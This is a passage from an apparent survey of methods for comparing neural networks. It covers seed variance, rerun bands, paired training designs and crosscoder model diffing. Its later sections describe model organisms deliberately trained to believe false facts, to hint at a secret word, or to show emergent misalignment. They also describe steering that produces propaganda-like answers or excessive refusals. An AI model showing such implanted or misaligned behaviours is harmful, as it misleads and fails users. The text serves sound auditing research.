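which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Between seeds it settled at about 0.5. On questions where two models would agree 25% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree 62.5% of the time. Two runs with almost the same accuracy can therefore give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

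In two of the ten largest models, training loss jumped suddenly and final accuracy was clearly lower than in the other eight. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, but if it is one in five, a researcher who trains one network with each of two equally good recipes has a 32% chance of getting exactly one bad run, and would probably blame the recipe. Statistics of the weights, such as their overall size, began to deviate in the two bad runs long before the scores fell. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably, so using these statistics to stop bad runs early would have saved little computation.

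Fine-tuning can vary as much. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three runs that differed only in seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek reasoning test. Error bars based on the number of test questions would be about ±3.4 points, but they cover only the choice of questions and not the variation between runs. To have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of size Δ at the usual 5% level, a researcher needs about

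n = 2 · (3.24 · σ / Δ)²

seeds per recipe, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ = 4.4 points, the largest effect in the project (6.3 points) called for 11 seeds per recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points called for 40. Three runs give only a rough value for σ, so these numbers are rough too.

The noise also depends on what one measures. The models from all three runs wrote their reasoning in Greek, including the one whose score collapsed, whereas the base model never did. A few runs are enough to distinguish such a large and consistent change from chance.

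### Starting weights, data order and hardware

Each new seed in the *PolyPythias* reruns changed both the starting weights and the way the training text was shuffled and packed into sequences, so the reruns don't show which of the two matters more. Separating their effects would require several sets of starting weights and several data orders, with a run for each combination.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, instead held everything fixed except a small change to the weights:

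1. Train a network for t steps.
2. Copy it and slightly change the copy's weights.
3. Finish training both networks on the same batches in the same order, with no other randomness.
4. Compare the finished networks.

For a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training made the copies diverge. The main evidence was a loss barrier, a rise in training loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Making the same change 0.5% of the way through training produced a much smaller barrier. Halfway through, only changes of about 10% of the starting weights' scale produced a barrier.

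The copies probably differ in more than the order of their neurons. Reordering neurons to align the copies did not lower the barrier, and pairs with higher barriers had less similar representations by CKA. Kwok and colleagues note that a better alignment method might still find a match.

Using the same seed for two recipes therefore removes less of the chance variation between the networks than it seems to. If the recipes differ from the first step, the difference will usually be far larger than a change to one weight, and it occurs when training is most sensitive to changes. The two networks may end up as far apart as networks trained from different seeds, even if the difference between the recipes is unimportant.

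Hardware can also perturb a training run slightly. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run with the same seed and batches on one machine. The two runs agreed exactly for five steps and then diverged, presumably because of such rounding. A fixed seed doesn't guarantee an exact repeat unless the software also forces every calculation to run in the same order.

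The recipe affects how sensitive training is. Kwok and colleagues found that larger batches and a longer warm-up (an initial period of smaller steps) made training more stable, while the Adam optimiser and a penalty on large weights made it less stable. Fine-tuning was generally more stable than training from scratch, but more pretraining did not always help. On two language tasks, the most heavily pretrained BERT had the largest barriers after fine-tuning. A researcher therefore can't measure run-to-run variation for one recipe and assume it applies to another.

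### The co-activation graph and the rerun band

Chen and colleagues applied this reasoning to the common claim that fine-tuning changed a model's internal structure. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to reproduce example answers, here 900 calls to software functions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to prefer the better of two answers. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates answers and training rewards the correct ones. The SFT and DPO runs used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, here with 0.37% as many parameters as the model.

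They then described each network by a *co-activation graph*, which records which latents in one layer tend to be active along with which latents in a later layer:

1. Run the network on 500 passages of general text and record the activations at the last position in layers 14 and 22.
2. Translate these activations into latents, using sparse autoencoders trained only on the base model.
3. Multiply the activation of each layer-14 latent by that of each layer-22 latent, keep the 2,000 largest products for each passage, and average over passages.
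4. Keep the 10,000 pairs of latents with the highest averages. These pairs are the graph's edges.

Using the base model's dictionaries for every network avoids mistaking a difference between dictionaries for a difference between networks. The distance between two graphs is 1 minus the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in either. If two graphs have 10,000 edges each and share 9,700, the distance is 1 − 9,700/10,300, or about 0.058.

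The *rerun band* is the range of distances between runs of the same recipe. Chen and colleagues count a contrast with the base model as outside the band only if it exceeds the distance between every pair of reruns.

| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Contrasts outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
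| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

Every kind of training moved the graph away from the base. A single GRPO run replaced nearly 200 of the 10,000 edges, but two GRPO runs differ from each other by about as much. Comparing the base with only one run could therefore lead someone to mistake chance variation for the effect of reinforcement learning.

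The SFT result held up under several checks. All 20 runs in a larger set were outside their band, as were four runs that trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA. SFT also stood out from the spread of the GRPO runs when Chen and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with random directions. SFT's effect can therefore be detected without having found the right features, although they are needed to describe which features changed.

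For DPO, the result depends on the measure. At 29 steps, none of the four contrasts fell outside the band when measured by CKA, one did by edge distance, and three did by the difference in average latent activations. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could report any of these.

The verdict also depended on the kind of GPU used to build the graphs. Chen and colleagues first built the base graph on one kind of GPU and many of the run graphs on others. With those graphs, the number of DPO contrasts outside the band rose from 0 to 2 to 4 as training lengthened from 12 to 29 to 60 steps, and they reported a dose effect. They later found that rebuilding the base graph on another kind of GPU moved it by 0.0367, about as far as changing the seed did. When they built every graph on one kind of GPU, the counts became 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew the claim.

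### What a contrast inside the band can hide

GRPO raised accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling tasks from 53% to about 89%, so something inside the network must have changed. The graph may not show this change because it covers general text instead of function calls. The GRPO runs also differed in length and, in one case, in reward, which could widen the band.

The band can also miss a change that every run shares. Suppose training moves each run 3 units in a common direction and 4 units in a direction of its own, with all these directions at right angles. Each run is √(3² + 4²) = 5 units from the base, but any two runs are √(4² + 4²) = 5.7 units apart, so every contrast falls inside the band despite the shared change. Averaging the runs' positions before comparing them with the base would help, because the individual parts partly cancel. With 16 runs, they shrink from 4 units to 1,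 while the shared part stays at 3. Chen and colleagues therefore treat contrasts inside the band as non-detections, and don't conclude that light reinforcement learning left the model's structure unchanged.

### Why 19 reruns are needed for p = 0.05

The distance from the base to the main SFT network was 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns. The standard deviation comes from the six distances among only four runs, which are too few to estimate reliably how often extreme results occur. The result would be practically impossible by chance if the distances followed a normal distribution, but four runs are too few to establish that they do.

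Chen and colleagues prove a limit that applies however large the effect is. They consider a base model and k reruns, and assume that fine-tuning has no effect beyond ordinary run-to-run variation. They then treat the base as one more run, so each of the k + 1 networks is equally likely to be in any position relative to the rest. A network is the odd one out if its distance to every other network exceeds all the distances among the others.

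Two networks can't both be the odd one out. If networks A and C both were, then for any third network G, A would have to be farther from G than C is, and C would have to be farther from G than A is, which is impossible.

So at most one of the k + 1 networks is the odd one out, and each is equally likely to be it. The chance that it is the base is therefore at most 1/(k + 1). This is the smallest p-value that k reruns can give, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. Four reruns can't give a p-value below 1/5, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns. The 20-run set reached 1/21, or about 0.048. Those runs form 190 pairs, but this doesn't lower the limit because the pairs all come from the same 20 runs.

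Treating the base as one more run is the weak point, because every fine-tuned network started from the base, which gives it a special position whether or not fine-tuning has a consistent effect. Chen and colleagues call this assumption a modelling choice. The p-value depends on it, so it is less reliable than the observation that every SFT run was much further from the base than from any other SFT run.

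Comparing two recipes avoids this assumption and needs fewer runs. At 29 steps, all four SFT runs were further from the base (0.0571–0.0615) than all four DPO runs (0.0317–0.0356). There are 70 ways to label four of the eight runs "SFT". If the recipes made no difference, all 70 would be equally likely. Only two of them separate the groups completely, by giving SFT either the four largest distances or the four smallest, so the probability of complete separation by chance is 2/70, or 1/35.

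Chen and colleagues calculated this probability after seeing the result. More importantly, the probability applies to the two recipes as wholes. The SFT runs used different data from the DPO runs and a learning rate ten times higher, so the comparison doesn't show that imitation changes a network more than preference learning does.

### The causal test

Most of the edges that SFT removed led to a single layer-22 latent that responds to numbers, spaces and markup. The layer-14 latents that lost the most weight respond to boilerplate text and function words. After SFT, the layer-14 and layer-22 latents were active together less strongly, but the causal link between them was no weaker. When Chen and colleagues ablated the main layer-14 latents, the layer-22 latent's activity rose by 4.9% in the base model and by 5.7% in the SFT model. The ablation therefore doesn't support the interpretation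 that SFT taught the model to respond less to boilerplate, which the removed edges might suggest.

They then ran a larger test and registered its design and decision rules in advance. It used two sets of layer-14 latents: set S, which had edges only in the SFT graph, and set B, which had edges only in the base graph. In each model, they replaced the contributions of one set with those from another passage and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. Call this change Δ(model, set). The quantity of interest was

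J = [Δ(SFT, S) − Δ(SFT, B)] − [Δ(base, S) − Δ(base, B)].

Latents that matter equally in both models cancel out. J is positive if the SFT-specific latents matter more after SFT than before it, relative to the base-specific ones. Under the rules, J could be interpreted only if each set had more effect in its own model than randomly chosen latents of similar frequency.

The test used 4,816 new passages and three sizes of graph:

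| Edges in graph | Effect of S in the SFT model, relative to random latents | J |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 times | Not read, because B had less effect than random latents in the base model |
| 5,000 | 22 times | −0.027 |
| 10,000 | 12 times | −0.016 |

The SFT-specific latents clearly influenced the output. But J was negative in the two tests that passed the check, with 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero. This means that the latents whose connections appeared in the graph after SFT became slightly less important relative to the others. The overall verdict under the registered rules was "mixed". The team dropped the word "rewiring" and claimed "calibrated structural displacement, not a changed mechanism".

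The reruns thus gave good evidence on the training question that SFT changed the graph by more than chance. Replacing activations gave a positive answer to the component question, at least for next-word predictions on general text. Nothing showed that SFT affected behaviour through the change in the graph. There was little evidence of any effect on behaviour to explain, since SFT's gain of 11 percentage points on the 100 function-calling tasks had a confidence interval from −3 to +24.

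### The same start with a reversed history

In a paired design, two runs are meant to differ only in the change being tested. Mutlu (2026) used this design in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* to test whether the order of early training has a lasting effect. Each pair of networks began with identical weights. One network trained on the handwritten digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other trained on the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same 10,000 batches containing all ten digits.

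Networks tend to forget earlier tasks, so without the final phase, the networks would differ simply because they had last been trained on different digits. Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks reached 97% accuracy and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Of the 20 pairs, 16 met this standard.

The matched pairs still differed internally. Their CKA, averaged over two layers, was 0.139 below the maximum of 1, and they classified about 3% of test images differently. Selecting only matched pairs doesn't explain this gap, because the gap across all 20 pairs was 0.153 at the end of the common phase. In five new pairs that continued training for 50,000 batches, it was 0.190.

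The gap also appeared when both early tasks contained all ten digits, upright in one task and rotated by 90 degrees in the other. The networks had retained similar information about digits. When Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on the frozen representations with 500 examples per digit, their average accuracy differed by only 0.09 percentage points between the two histories.

These results are good evidence that networks with the same accuracy can keep different representations through long common training. It is less certain that the *order* of the tasks caused the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the gap, 0.127–0.153, excludes zero, but so would the interval for any set of pairs that were not identical, because a shortfall in CKA can't be negative and so chance differences never cancel out. The natural comparison is with the gap between two networks that both learn 0–4 first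 but differ in something unimportant, such as one starting weight. Given what Kwok and colleagues found, such networks might also diverge. If their gap were also about 0.139, reversing the tasks would have had no more effect than any small early disturbance.

Mutlu also replaced the ReLU with a version that lets a small part of negative signals through, so that neurons can't stop learning completely. This reduced the gap at 50,000 batches from 0.155 to 0.115, and it fell in all five pairs. Neurons that switch off early may help preserve traces of early training, though with five pairs the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.097).

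The experiment's small scale is a serious limitation. It used MNIST, an easy dataset, and a network with only two convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It shows that such a gap is possible, but not how large or lasting the gap would be in a language model.

### Comparing distributions of models

In *MODELDIFF*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) compare the distributions of models that two training recipes produce. They look for a change to the input, such as adding a spider web to a picture, that affects the predictions of one recipe's models but not the other's. They average the effect over inputs and over the randomness of training, so one unusual run has little influence on it.

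Their method needs no match between neurons. It describes each recipe by how its models depend on individual training examples:

1. Train many models with each recipe on random subsets of the same training data.
2. For each test image, use regression to estimate how much including each training example changes the result. This gives a vector with one entry per training example.
3. Scale the two recipes' vectors for each test image to length 1, and remove from the first the part that points in the same direction as the second. If the vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), the remainder is (0, 0.8).
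4. Find the main directions among the remainders, and look at the test images that align with them most.
5. Guess what those images have in common, add that feature to other images, and measure how each recipe's models respond.

Entry 17 of each vector refers to training example 17, whatever the architecture or seed, so researchers can compare the vectors directly. They have to align neuron activations before comparing them.

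One case study compared image classifiers trained with and without data augmentation (randomly flipping and cropping the training pictures). The method picked out pictures of spiders on webs. Adding a web to random images raised the average confidence in "spider" by 15% for models trained with augmentation, but by only 1% for models trained without it. In another study, a yellow patch raised confidence in "landbird" by 12% for models trained from scratch and lowered it by 4% for models pretrained on ImageNet.

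The last step guards against overinterpreting a group of pictures, because a wrong guess would produce little difference when tested. The result is a causal claim about how a training recipe affects its models' behaviour, but it doesn't identify the internal parts responsible. Models trained with augmentation respond more to webs, and they might do so through the same neurons in every run or through different ones. The method also requires far more training than most researchers could afford for a large language model.

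### Networks that respond differently to further training

A researcher who can't rerun pretraining might look for two similar existing networks and fine-tune them differently. This plan assumes that networks that look alike will respond alike to further training. Truong (2026) tested that assumption in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*.

The networks were one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. Truong saved 114 checkpoints from 20 runs and trained three pairs of branches from each checkpoint. In one branch of each pair, Truong disturbed training by tripling the penalty on large weights for 200 steps. Both branches started from the same weights and used the same batches, and Truong checked beforehand that repeating a branch gave exactly the same numbers. Truong measured the response to the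 disturbance as the difference in log test loss between the two branches.

Excluding stable differences between runs, differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the variance in this response after 500 steps, and differences between repeated continuations accounted for 7%. So each checkpoint has a characteristic response. By 2,000 steps, the checkpoints' share had fallen to 53% because the repeated continuations had drifted apart.

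Truong then tried to predict the response from 15 statistics of each checkpoint's weights, representations and gradients. Within a run, these statistics predicted some of the variation that weight size and loss did not. Using them to pair checkpoints with similar responses across independent runs seemed to improve the matches by 16.1%. But when Truong ran placebo tests, shuffling the part of the statistics that weight size and loss could not predict, the median improvement was still 12.9%, and in 30% of the tests it was at least as large as the real one. A further check showed that the test would reliably detect a signal about eight times as strong as the one in the real statistics, but it could have missed a weaker one.

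This experiment covered only one small task and one kind of disturbance, but it suggests that two networks with matching loss and internal statistics may not be interchangeable starting points. If they respond differently to the same fine-tuning, part of the difference between the fine-tuned networks comes from their starting points.

### Pairing, randomising and replicating

Pairing removes differences in whatever the two runs share, such as their starting weights. How much it helps depends on how long the runs stay similar. If single runs have standard deviation σ and paired runs have correlation ρ, the average difference over n pairs has a standard error of

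√(2σ²(1 − ρ)/n).

With ten pairs of runs and a standard deviation of 4.4 points across runs, the standard error of the mean difference is 2.0 points if paired runs are uncorrelated and 0.9 points if their correlation is 0.8. Runs that diverge from the first steps may have a correlation close to zero, in which case pairing them doesn't help. Starting both branches from the same partly trained checkpoint, as Truong did, can keep them similar for longer, since training becomes less sensitive to small changes as it goes on. But the comparison then leaves out any effect the training change would have had before that checkpoint.

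Randomising keeps factors outside the recipe from varying systematically with it. If all the runs of recipe A use one cluster and all those of recipe B use another, differences between the clusters look like effects of the recipe. Assigning runs to machines at random prevents this on average, and using a single kind of machine, as Chen and colleagues did for their final graphs, prevents it directly. Randomising can't separate the effects of changes within the recipe itself, such as SFT's higher learning rate, which would have been the same on any machine.

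Replicating shows how much runs vary and makes the estimate of the average effect more precise, but it doesn't correct an error that every run shares. Chen and colleagues found such an error in their first DPO dataset, which they had meant to teach the model to prefer correct function calls to incorrect ones. All 900 rejected answers were long passages of reasoning with no function call, so training on these pairs would have taught the model to prefer one format to another. They rebuilt the dataset before training. If they hadn't, every seed could have given the same result, and that agreement would have made the wrong interpretation look better supported.

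## Learned feature comparisons between a base model and its fine-tuned version

A sparse autoencoder trained only on the base model may have no latent for a feature that fine-tuning added. If researchers train a second autoencoder on the fine-tuned model, some latents will fail to match even where the models don't differ, because two autoencoders often divide up even a single network differently. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that trains on both models at once, so the models share one set of latents and no matching is needed.

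### How a crosscoder works

Call the base model A and the fine-tuned model B. Training a crosscoder on one layer goes as follows:

1. Run the same text through both models and record the paired activation vectors h_A and h_B at the same position.
2. Compute a single activation for each latent j from both vectors: f_j = ReLU(u_j·h_A + v_j·h_B + constant).
3. Reconstruct each model's vector from the same latent activations, but with a separate set of decoder directions for each model: ĥ_A = Σ f_j a_j and ĥ_B = Σ f_j b_j, plus a constant in each case.
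4. Adjust all these vectors to minimise the average over texts of

‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σ f_j (‖a_j‖ + ‖b_j‖).

The last term is an L1 penalty, which charges for the total size of the latents' contributions.

If only the fine-tuned model has a feature, its latent needs a direction b_j but no direction a_j. Researchers therefore look at the lengths of the two directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the norm ratio

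Δ_j = ½ · [1 + (‖b_j‖ − ‖a_j‖) / max(‖a_j‖, ‖b_j‖)].

A latent's ratio is 0 if only its base direction has any length, ½ if its two directions are equally long, and 1 if only its fine-tuned direction has any length. Their fine-tuned model was a chat model, so they call latents above 0.9 "chat-only", those below 0.1 "base-only" and those between 0.4 and 0.6 "shared". A latent with a length of 0.1 in the base model and 1 in the chat model has a ratio of 0.95, so it counts as chat-only.

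Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents with only one direction arise because the penalty adds the two lengths separately. For the latent with lengths 0.1 and 1, shrinking the shorter direction to zero lowers the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors concatenated, √(0.1² + 1²), the reduction would be only 0.005, so there would be little pressure to remove the shorter direction completely.

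A limited dictionary creates a bias the other way. A shared latent adds twice as much to the penalty, but it also reduces the error in two models, so a useful shared latent brings twice the net benefit. Training therefore favors shared features, and a latent for only one model has to cover more to be learned. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, the exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. They reproduced this pattern in artificial data with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 features and 4,096 latents. A crosscoder can thus miss small differences between models and also show differences that don't exist.

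### Two false differences from the L1 penalty

Minder and colleagues identify two ways in which a feature of both models can end up with a chat-only latent.

They call the first *complete shrinkage*. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base, and suppose the latent's activation is 1 whenever the concept is present. If the concept has strength m in a model and the latent's direction there has length n, the loss includes

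(m − n)² + λn,

which is smallest at n = m − λ/2, or at n = 0 if that would be negative. With λ = 0.8, the chat direction has length 0.6 and the base direction has length 0. The norm ratio is exactly 1, although the concept is present in the base model at almost a third of its strength in the chat model.

The second artefact, *latent decoupling*, can occur even if the concept is equally strong in both models. If it has strength 1 in each, one shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent with the same directions have a combined penalty of (1 + 0) + (0 + 1) = 2. Both options also reconstruct the activations perfectly, so their losses are equal and training does not favour the shared latent.

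Decoupling is especially misleading when the models use a concept on overlapping sets of texts. For example, both models might use it on news, only the base model on fiction, and only the chat model on conversations. An accurate dictionary would have three latents, one for each case. But two latents, one per model, achieve the same loss, and the chat-only latent is then also active on news, where the base model uses the concept too.

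Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, classed as chat-only and base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, while in others, their activity overlapped substantially. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had noticed a related oddity in their base and fine-tuned models, which had nearly the same number of exclusive latents. The interpretable ones also responded to similar contexts, such as chatbot conversations. They could produce this symmetry artificially by drawing features from a common pool and letting some be active in the two models at different times.

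### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

*Latent scaling* is Minder and colleagues' test for these artefacts. For a chat-only latent with activation f and chat direction b, they find the multiple β that makes βfb fit the base model's activations best, and then do the same for the chat model. The ratio

ν = β_base / β_chat

should be near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example it is 0.3, while the norm ratio suggested that the base lacked the concept entirely.

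To tell the artefacts apart, they apply the same calculation to two parts of the base model's activations. If the latent fits the part that the other latents leave unexplained, the penalty has shrunk a useful direction. If it fits the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model, other latents already represent the same thing. They accept a latent as chat-specific if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5.

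They also replaced the crosscoder's L1 sparsity penalty with *BatchTopK*. For a batch of n texts, it keeps the n·k largest latent activations, weighted by the lengths of their directions, and sets the rest to zero. This removes the pressure that caused shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because a concept that both models use on the same text takes up one of the n·k places if its latent is shared and two if it is split. The accurate dictionary for the news, fiction and conversation example still needs three latents instead of two, so there must be room for the extra one.

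On the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the scaling test. The BatchTopK crosscoder produced fewer, but most of them passed. Minder and colleagues found similar effects in chat models from the Llama 3 family and in models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning.

BatchTopK still favours shared latents. For example, a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, takes priority over a latent that lowers it by 1.0 in only one model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but decoupling also increased, and the number of chat-only latents that passed the test didn't rise.

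### Whether chat-specific latents affect behaviour

A latent can be specific to the chat model without explaining anything the model does. To measure the effect on behaviour, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. They then measured how far the predicted next tokens were from the chat model's own, using KL divergence. The gap is largest at the start of a response. For nine early tokens, the BatchTopK latents reduced it as follows:

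| What they added to the base activations | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|
| Everything the crosscoder reconstructs of the difference | 78% |
| The more chat-specific half of 3,176 latents, by norm ratio | 50% |
| The less chat-specific half | 6% |

With the L1 crosscoder, the half of the latents with higher norm ratios did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the same latents by latent scaling identified the important ones almost as well as BatchTopK did. So the L1 crosscoder had learned useful latents, but the norm ratio didn't distinguish them from the rest.

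The latents account for much less of the difference over whole responses. The crosscoder's full reconstruction closed 59% of the gap, and the part of the difference it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. A researcher who reads only the list of latents could therefore miss much of what distinguishes the two models.

About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying all of the chat model's activations at only those markers closed the gap at least as well as the more chat-specific half of the latents did. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the effect depends on the concepts the latents represent and how much on changing the activations at those few positions.

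### Old features that look new

Even a latent that passes the scaling test may represent something the base model already had. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature learned during chat training from an existing one that has become active in new contexts. Fine-tuning can also rotate a feature's direction, and Barez and colleagues warn that dictionary-based methods currently cannot tell a rotated feature from a new one.

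Suppose the base model represents flattery along (1, 0) and fine-tuning moves it to (0, 1). A crosscoder could represent this change correctly with one shared latent that has a different direction in each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret shared latents whose two directions have low cosine similarity as the same feature used differently. But the crosscoder could also use a separate latent for each model with the same total L1 penalty, and the fine-tuned model's latent would then look like a new flattery feature.

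Latent scaling doesn't solve this problem, because it looks for the *chat* direction in the base model's activations. If the two directions differ by an angle θ and the concept is equally strong in both models, the ratio is cos θ. It is 0.71 for a rotation of 45 degrees and falls below the 0.5 threshold once the rotation exceeds 60 degrees. The rotation may not affect behaviour, since changes in later layers could cancel it.

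A researcher can check for rotation by training a linear classifier to detect flattery from the base model's activations. If the classifier works well on new texts, the activations already contained that information, though the base model may not have used it. In that case, fine-tuning did not create the representation of flattery, but it might still have changed how the model uses that information.

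A real change in a feature can also be a by-product of fine-tuning. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Minegishi and colleagues propose that narrow fine-tuning affects unrelated behaviour because strengthening one feature also strengthens others whose directions overlap with it. If the target feature lies along (1, 0) and another lies along (0.6, 0.8), adding 1 along the target direction raises the projection onto the other by 0.6. A crosscoder might find both changes, even though training targeted only the first.

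### Dedicated features for different architectures

A crosscoder doesn't need the two models to have the same number of neurons, because each has its own encoder and decoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used this flexibility to compare models from different developers. They also introduced the *dedicated-feature crosscoder*, which divides the dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. The loss is essentially

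‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖²,

where ĥ_A uses only A's latents and the shared ones, and ĥ_B only B's and the shared ones. A's latents have no direction in B at all, so training cannot turn them into shared latents.

On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was small. It usually produced more false positives too, some of which were shared concepts in the wrong part of the dictionary, while others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. The researcher sets the number of exclusive latents before training, so that number is not evidence of how much the two models differ.

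Researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One latent exclusive to Qwen concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. They tested this latent by steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes. Adding the direction made Qwen's answers about sensitive Chinese topics more like propaganda, and subtracting it made them less so. Adding the direction of a latent exclusive to Llama made that model assert American superiority, but subtracting it had no interpretable effect. In a second comparison, they found a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals on copyright grounds, a difference they hadn't known about. With enough steering on this latent, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

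Jiralerspong and Bricken found these examples by selecting latents with potentially concerning descriptions and then testing them. They say that most exclusive latents don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend using the method to find candidates to check with other methods.

They also trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, to check whether the latents seemed exclusive only because the same features were rotated in the other model. They used the map to translate a latent's direction, steered both models, and had a language model rate how similar the resulting behaviours were. The political and copyright latents all received the highest score for exclusivity, so the best linear map they could train did not reproduce those latents' effects. They limit the conclusion to representations. Llama may encode what alignment with the Party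 is, but it has no corresponding direction that linear translation can find. They make no claim about which part of training produced the latents, which this comparison couldn't show because the two models differ in almost everything.

Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions in preliminary experiments, which produced pairs of near-duplicate exclusive features. But the design can work on a base model and its fine-tuned version. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) report a small set of latents that mediate the ability to call software tools in a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained by reinforcement learning.

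### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject may change activations so little that a crosscoder can reconstruct both models well without representing the change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a loss for the difference between the models:

‖(h_B − h_A) − Σ f_j (b_j − a_j)‖², summing over non-shared latents only.

They reserve 80% of the dictionary for non-shared latents and leave the shared 20% out of this sum so that those latents can't absorb the difference. They also generate answers to general prompts with both models and run each answer through both. These answers differ in ways that reflect the fine-tuning, which makes the difference between the models easier to find.

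Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models trained to show a known behaviour. Two were trained to treat false facts as true, one to give hints about a secret word without revealing it, and one on number sequences that produced a preference for cats despite being apparently unrelated to them. The other six showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects. For each organism, they selected the three non-shared latents most specific to the fine-tuned model by relative decoder length. They steered with each latent and examined the texts that activated it most.

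In all ten cases, at least one latent affected the trained behaviour. One model had learned from synthetic documents that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. Steering with the main latent made the base model endorse this claim, which it otherwise rejected. Steering also produced emergent misalignment in the base model. The base model's later layers could therefore already turn these directions into the behaviour, so fine-tuning may only have made an existing mechanism active more often, rather than building a new one.

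Some of the ten successes were clearer than others. For the model that liked cats, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts. In the base model, steering increased talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. The evidence was better when the prompt asked for a favourite animal, because subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned model removed its preference for cats.

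Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder, but they define a false positive as a model organism for which a method finds *no* latent with a causal effect, which most researchers would call a miss. By the same definition, a crosscoder with designated shared latents had a rate of 40%, because it found a usable latent in six of the ten model organisms. A false positive ordinarily means a latent that the method picks out but that has no effect. Delta-Crosscoder had many of these, since in most cases only the top-ranked of the three latents affected the behaviour.

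As a control, Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For every non-shared latent, the base model's share of the two decoder lengths stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths, and none of the latents passed the causal tests. This shows that the method doesn't produce false differences between identical models. But the test is easy, because identical models have identical activations on every text, so there is no difference for the extra loss to capture. A harder test would compare the base model with a version fine-tuned on something irrelevant, or compare two fine-tuning runs that differ only in seed. The second comparison would show how much latents differ between reruns.

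### Latents that recur without a detectable effect

*Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, by Fujisawa and Kondo, reports a much less encouraging result for reinforcement learning on mathematics. They trained crosscoders on Qwen3-4B and a version of it fine-tuned with GRPO and LoRA, then selected latents that scored high for being specific to one model. These latents recurred in crosscoders trained from different seeds, a good sign by the usual standards for dictionaries, and the check for recurrence was designed not to depend on particular words.

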